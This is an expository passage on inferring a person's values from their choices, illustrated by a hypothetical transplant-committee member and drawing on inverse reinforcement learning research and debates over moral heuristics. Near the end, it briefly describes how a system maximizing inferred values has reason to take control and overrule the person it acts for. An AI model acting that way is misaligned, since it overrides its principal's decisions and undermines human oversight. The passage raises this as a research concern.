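Adaptive questions also helped less when the fitted model had the wrong form. Some simulated people scored patients with a short series of if-then rules, for example by checking whether a patient was over 50 and ignoring the exact age. The program still fitted a weighted sum. With few features, the adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse, and with many features, the Bayesian method did only slightly better. A program that assumes a weighted sum selects questions to estimate the weights, and those questions may not reveal a threshold.

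Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight when a person's preferences are likely to change early on. This would help if Ruth had adopted a new rule, but it would discount useful earlier answers if she had only been making mistakes. A researcher could find out which had happened by mixing some of her earliest questions in with the new ones.

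## Whether to copy the shortcut or the value behind it

Suppose a hospital wants a program to allocate kidneys on Ruth's behalf. She has judged a few hundred pairs of patients, and in every pair exactly one patient had dependents. Each time, she checked only which patient had dependents and chose that one. A weighted sum fitted to these choices gives waiting time a weight of almost zero.

That describes her choices correctly but doesn't explain why waiting time had no effect on them. Ruth may think waiting time shouldn't matter. Or she may care about it a great deal but not have looked, because she had forty files to read before lunch. The program should leave waiting time out if she doesn't value it, but if she just didn't have time to check, leaving it out could give kidneys to patients she would have turned down had she looked.

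Pairs in which both patients have dependents would help a little. If Ruth then chose the one who had waited longer, that would show she cares about waiting at least somewhat. But it wouldn't show whether she would let a long wait outweigh dependents if she considered both. And if she tossed a coin, she might still care about waiting but not have checked how long each patient had waited.

### Many values behind the same choices

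Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which says how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns those values into behaviour. Behaviour, written π, is what results when the procedure runs on the values:

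p(R) = π.

A researcher observes only the person's behavior, π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The table applies this to Ruth, using only two yes-or-no cues, whether a patient has dependents and whether the wait has been long. Patient H has dependents and a short wait, and patient J has a long wait and no dependents. In every row, Ruth picks the patient with dependents, and tosses a coin if both patients have dependents or neither does. The rows therefore agree on all six pairs of patient profiles that two cues allow.

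| What Ruth values | How she decides | Better patient by her own values |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents 1 point, long wait 0 | Adds up the points and picks the higher total | H |
| Dependents 2 points, long wait 3 | Looks at dependents and nothing else | J |
| Dependents −1 point, long wait 0 | Adds up the points and picks the lower total | J |
| Nothing | Picks patients with dependents out of habit | neither |

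The third row is absurd, since it describes someone who wants to keep kidneys from people with dependents and fails every time, but it fits the choices perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values are compatible with any behaviour. They call the proof trivial, because there is always a possible procedure that disregards the values and produces exactly that behaviour. They also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how badly a system can do when it doesn't know the values. Whatever the system does, there are some values under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

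When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the values and the procedure.

1. Take the shortest explanation that fits. Running its procedure on its values gives the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone needs to be hardly any longer.
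2. A few more symbols turn that program into an empty explanation like the last row of the table, in which the person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
3. The empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one, and a preference for short explanations can't rule it out.

Reversing both the values and the procedure, as in the third row, also takes only a few symbols, so every explanation has an opposite of about the same length. The number of symbols depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

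They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the empty ones. A realistic account would have to state how strong each human bias is and when it occurs, including, for example, that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result they did prove is a serious problem even without this claim. In Ruth's case, simplicity may even favour the wrong answer, because the second row needs a value for waiting time that has no effect on any of her choices.

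Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that values are unknowable. People judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that didn't come from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Ruth's colleagues would dismiss the third row at once because they assume that nobody on the committee wants to harm people with dependents. They would find it much harder to choose between the first two rows, since both describe a decent person.

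Knowing the steps in someone's reasoning can help reveal what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may have the opposite aim, to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. Someone who could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which aim she had, provided they understood what each step in her thinking represented.

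Ruth's steps are less revealing. If an experimenter hid the waiting times in a box and she never opened it, she might not care about waiting time, or she might just be in a hurry. The experimenter would learn more if she read the waiting times and still chose by dependents every time, since that would at least rule out that she hadn't looked.

### Building the limitation into the model

A more promising approach is to model particular human limitations and infer them together with the values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

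Evans and colleagues modelled false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts this way values a reward at its amount divided by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient they are. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

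Their program calculates how probable the observed actions would be for many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, someone eats out three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The person takes a longer route to the café that avoids passing a doughnut shop. The program gives a probability of 59 per cent that the person prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. If the model leaves out impatience, the result is that the person prefers doughnuts and chose the café by a random slip.

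The same reasoning could reveal that Ruth values waiting time. Suppose she chooses between patients like H and J three times, picking H twice when she is in a hurry and J once when she has a free afternoon. Suppose also that she makes a mistake in one choice out of ten. If she cares only about dependents, the probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If she cares more about a long wait but considers only dependents when she is in a hurry, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is nine times as high.

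But another explanation also gives 0.729. Ruth may care more about dependents but, on free afternoons, start to worry that her colleagues will accuse her of letting people jump the queue. The three choices aren't enough to tell whether hurry or reflection keeps her from acting on her values. A researcher who lists only hurry as a limitation will conclude that she cares more about waiting time, while one who lists only worry about colleagues will conclude that she cares more about dependents.

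The method of Evans and colleagues therefore depends on a list of possible people that the researcher draws up in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption is unavoidable. Evans and colleagues also judged their program by comparing its conclusions with those of ordinary people, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority. Of the 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, which could be an even split given the margin of error of seven points.

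### Later results

Later work has strengthened the case for modelling people's limitations. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a person's mistakes can be informative about their values if the researcher models them correctly, as the detour was in the restaurant example. Wrongly assuming the person is rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a richer model of how people value outcomes for others can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself.

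These methods still need the researcher's description of how people choose to be roughly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong assumption about this leads to inferring the wrong values even when the model fits behaviour perfectly, and that the model may then mispredict what people do in new circumstances. It also describes a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their values up to a constant. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that any number of environments may not be enough, because the proof takes the person's way of deciding as known.

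Researchers could instead try to learn from data how people decide. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2019 attempt to do this in one step and infer people's values in another, which ran into serious practical difficulties. People may also still be learning which choices serve their values, as a new committee member might be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can recover such learners' preferences under certain conditions, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

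*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards have a different scale. It proposes changing something and seeing how the person responds. With Ruth, the hospital could print waiting times in large type next to the information about dependents. If she began to choose patients like J, she had probably cared about waiting times before but not looked at them.

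Even this requires the hospital to assume that Ruth's choices reflect her values better when she has seen more of the relevant facts. Her new choices can't establish that on their own, because someone who is swayed by whatever is in large type would make the same ones. Most people would accept the assumption, and Ruth herself could confirm or reject it.

### Whether the shortcut is an error

So far, we have treated stopping at dependents as a limitation whenever Ruth cares about waiting time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would often agree. He argued in 2005 that moral rules of thumb work well in the situations they came from, but people treat them as principles and apply them where the original justification no longer holds.

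One of Sunstein's examples comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which participants chose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, accepting almost twice the risk of death. Sunstein thinks they were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust, which makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags.

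Punishment is another example. If only half of the people a company injures ever receive compensation, an economist would double the damages in the cases that succeed, because otherwise the company pays for only half the harm it does. Sunstein and his colleagues told people how likely a wrongdoer was to be caught, but this did not affect the damages people awarded. In a second experiment, most people rejected adjusting penalties this way. Sunstein concludes that people set punishments by how outraged they are and overlook deterrence.

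Koehler and Gershoff disputed Sunstein's reading of their experiment. An airbag that kills a driver can destroy a family's trust in carmakers and safety agencies and make the world feel more dangerous. People may reasonably accept some extra risk, within limits, to avoid that. On this view, the participants were pursuing a value that Sunstein had left out of his calculation.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected to the punishment example. Jurors know that their job is to decide what this defendant deserves, and that courts deliberately withhold much of the information needed to judge wider consequences. Legislatures and agencies have that information and can deal with deterrence. Jurors who disregard the chance of detection may therefore care about deterrence but leave it to them. Ruth could be doing the same with waiting time. If the hospital already gives patients points for waiting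 before their files reach her, a program that added waiting time to her judgments would count it twice.

Other commentators questioned the standard Sunstein uses to identify errors. He relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, possibly alongside rights and other concerns. Matthew Adler, a law professor, pointed out that this is too weak to show that anyone made a mistake, because a person can agree that consequences matter and still think something else matters more. To call these judgments errors, Sunstein needs the more controversial claim that consequences often outweigh other concerns. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thought Sunstein should defend a demanding standard such as utilitarianism, whether or not most people accept it.

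The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggested using a person's own standard to decide whether a habit of judgment is an error. In a study they described, managers judged an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers were harsher when the consequences happened to be severe. When the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, while the conservatives thought it right to punish according to the result. Punishing by result was therefore an error by the liberals' own standard, but not by the conservatives'.

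This is the most useful standard for a program that acts for one person, because the programmer doesn't have to settle moral philosophy. But it only works if people can reconsider their judgments. Jonathan Haidt doubted that they often can. He wrote that in several hundred interviews about harmless taboo violations, he had never seen anyone realize that their intuition was mistaken. That seems too pessimistic, since approval rose during the interviews in his own study of the brother and sister.

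Gigerenzer places Sunstein among those who treat departures from a utilitarian calculation as moral pitfalls. Gigerenzer rejects that calculation as the standard for an uncertain world, and thinks a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Ruth might be right to ignore waiting times if the hospital's records of them were unreliable.

If there is no agreed standard for showing that Ruth's rule is wrong, as Gigerenzer argues, there is also none for showing that it works better than weighing everything. Ruth would have to say what she wanted the rule to achieve before anyone could compare the two.

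### Acting on Ruth's behalf

If Sunstein is right about Ruth, the program should work out what her shortcut is for and depart from it where it fails to serve that purpose, which would sometimes mean overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that maximizes someone's inferred values has a reason to take control whenever that person's choices fall short of them. If the program has inferred the wrong values, it will overrule Ruth when she is right. Cousins and colleagues raise a similar question when they ask whether to model a person's actual process or an idealized one.

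If Gigerenzer is right, the program should copy the shortcut only where the conditions that make it work still hold. Some of those conditions concern Ruth. Reading forty files takes her a morning but takes a program less than a second, so the shortcut would save the program almost no time. Gigerenzer also holds that changing people's surroundings can improve their behaviour more than trying to change their beliefs, as the organ-donor default suggests. The hospital could put waiting time on the first page of each file and leave the decisions to Ruth.

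What the program should do depends on why she stops, and each reason suggests a different test.

| Why Ruth stops at dependents | What the program should do | What would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks waiting shouldn't count | Ignore waiting time | She sees the waiting times and her choices stay the same |
| She has no time to look | Count waiting time | Her choices change once the waiting times are easy to see |
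| She distrusts the records | Count waiting time if the records are sound | Her choices change after someone checks the records |
| The hospital already gives points for waiting | Ignore waiting time while the points exist | Her choices change when the hospital abolishes the points |

Without such tests, the hospital can say that the program matches Ruth's choices but not that it serves her values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that systems trained on people's comparisons can behave usefully even though nobody has shown that the scores they learn measure what is good for those people.

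The program may not need to know exactly what Ruth values to be able to help. Suppose the hospital has narrowed the possibilities to the first two rows of the earlier table, so that Ruth either doesn't value waiting time or values it more than dependents. In three of the six pairs, both sets of values favour the same patient. In another two, the patients match on dependents and only one has waited a long time. Choosing that patient is right if Ruth values waiting time, and no worse by her standards if she doesn't. Only the choice between H and J depends on which explanation is true, and the program could show her both waiting times and ask her about that pair.
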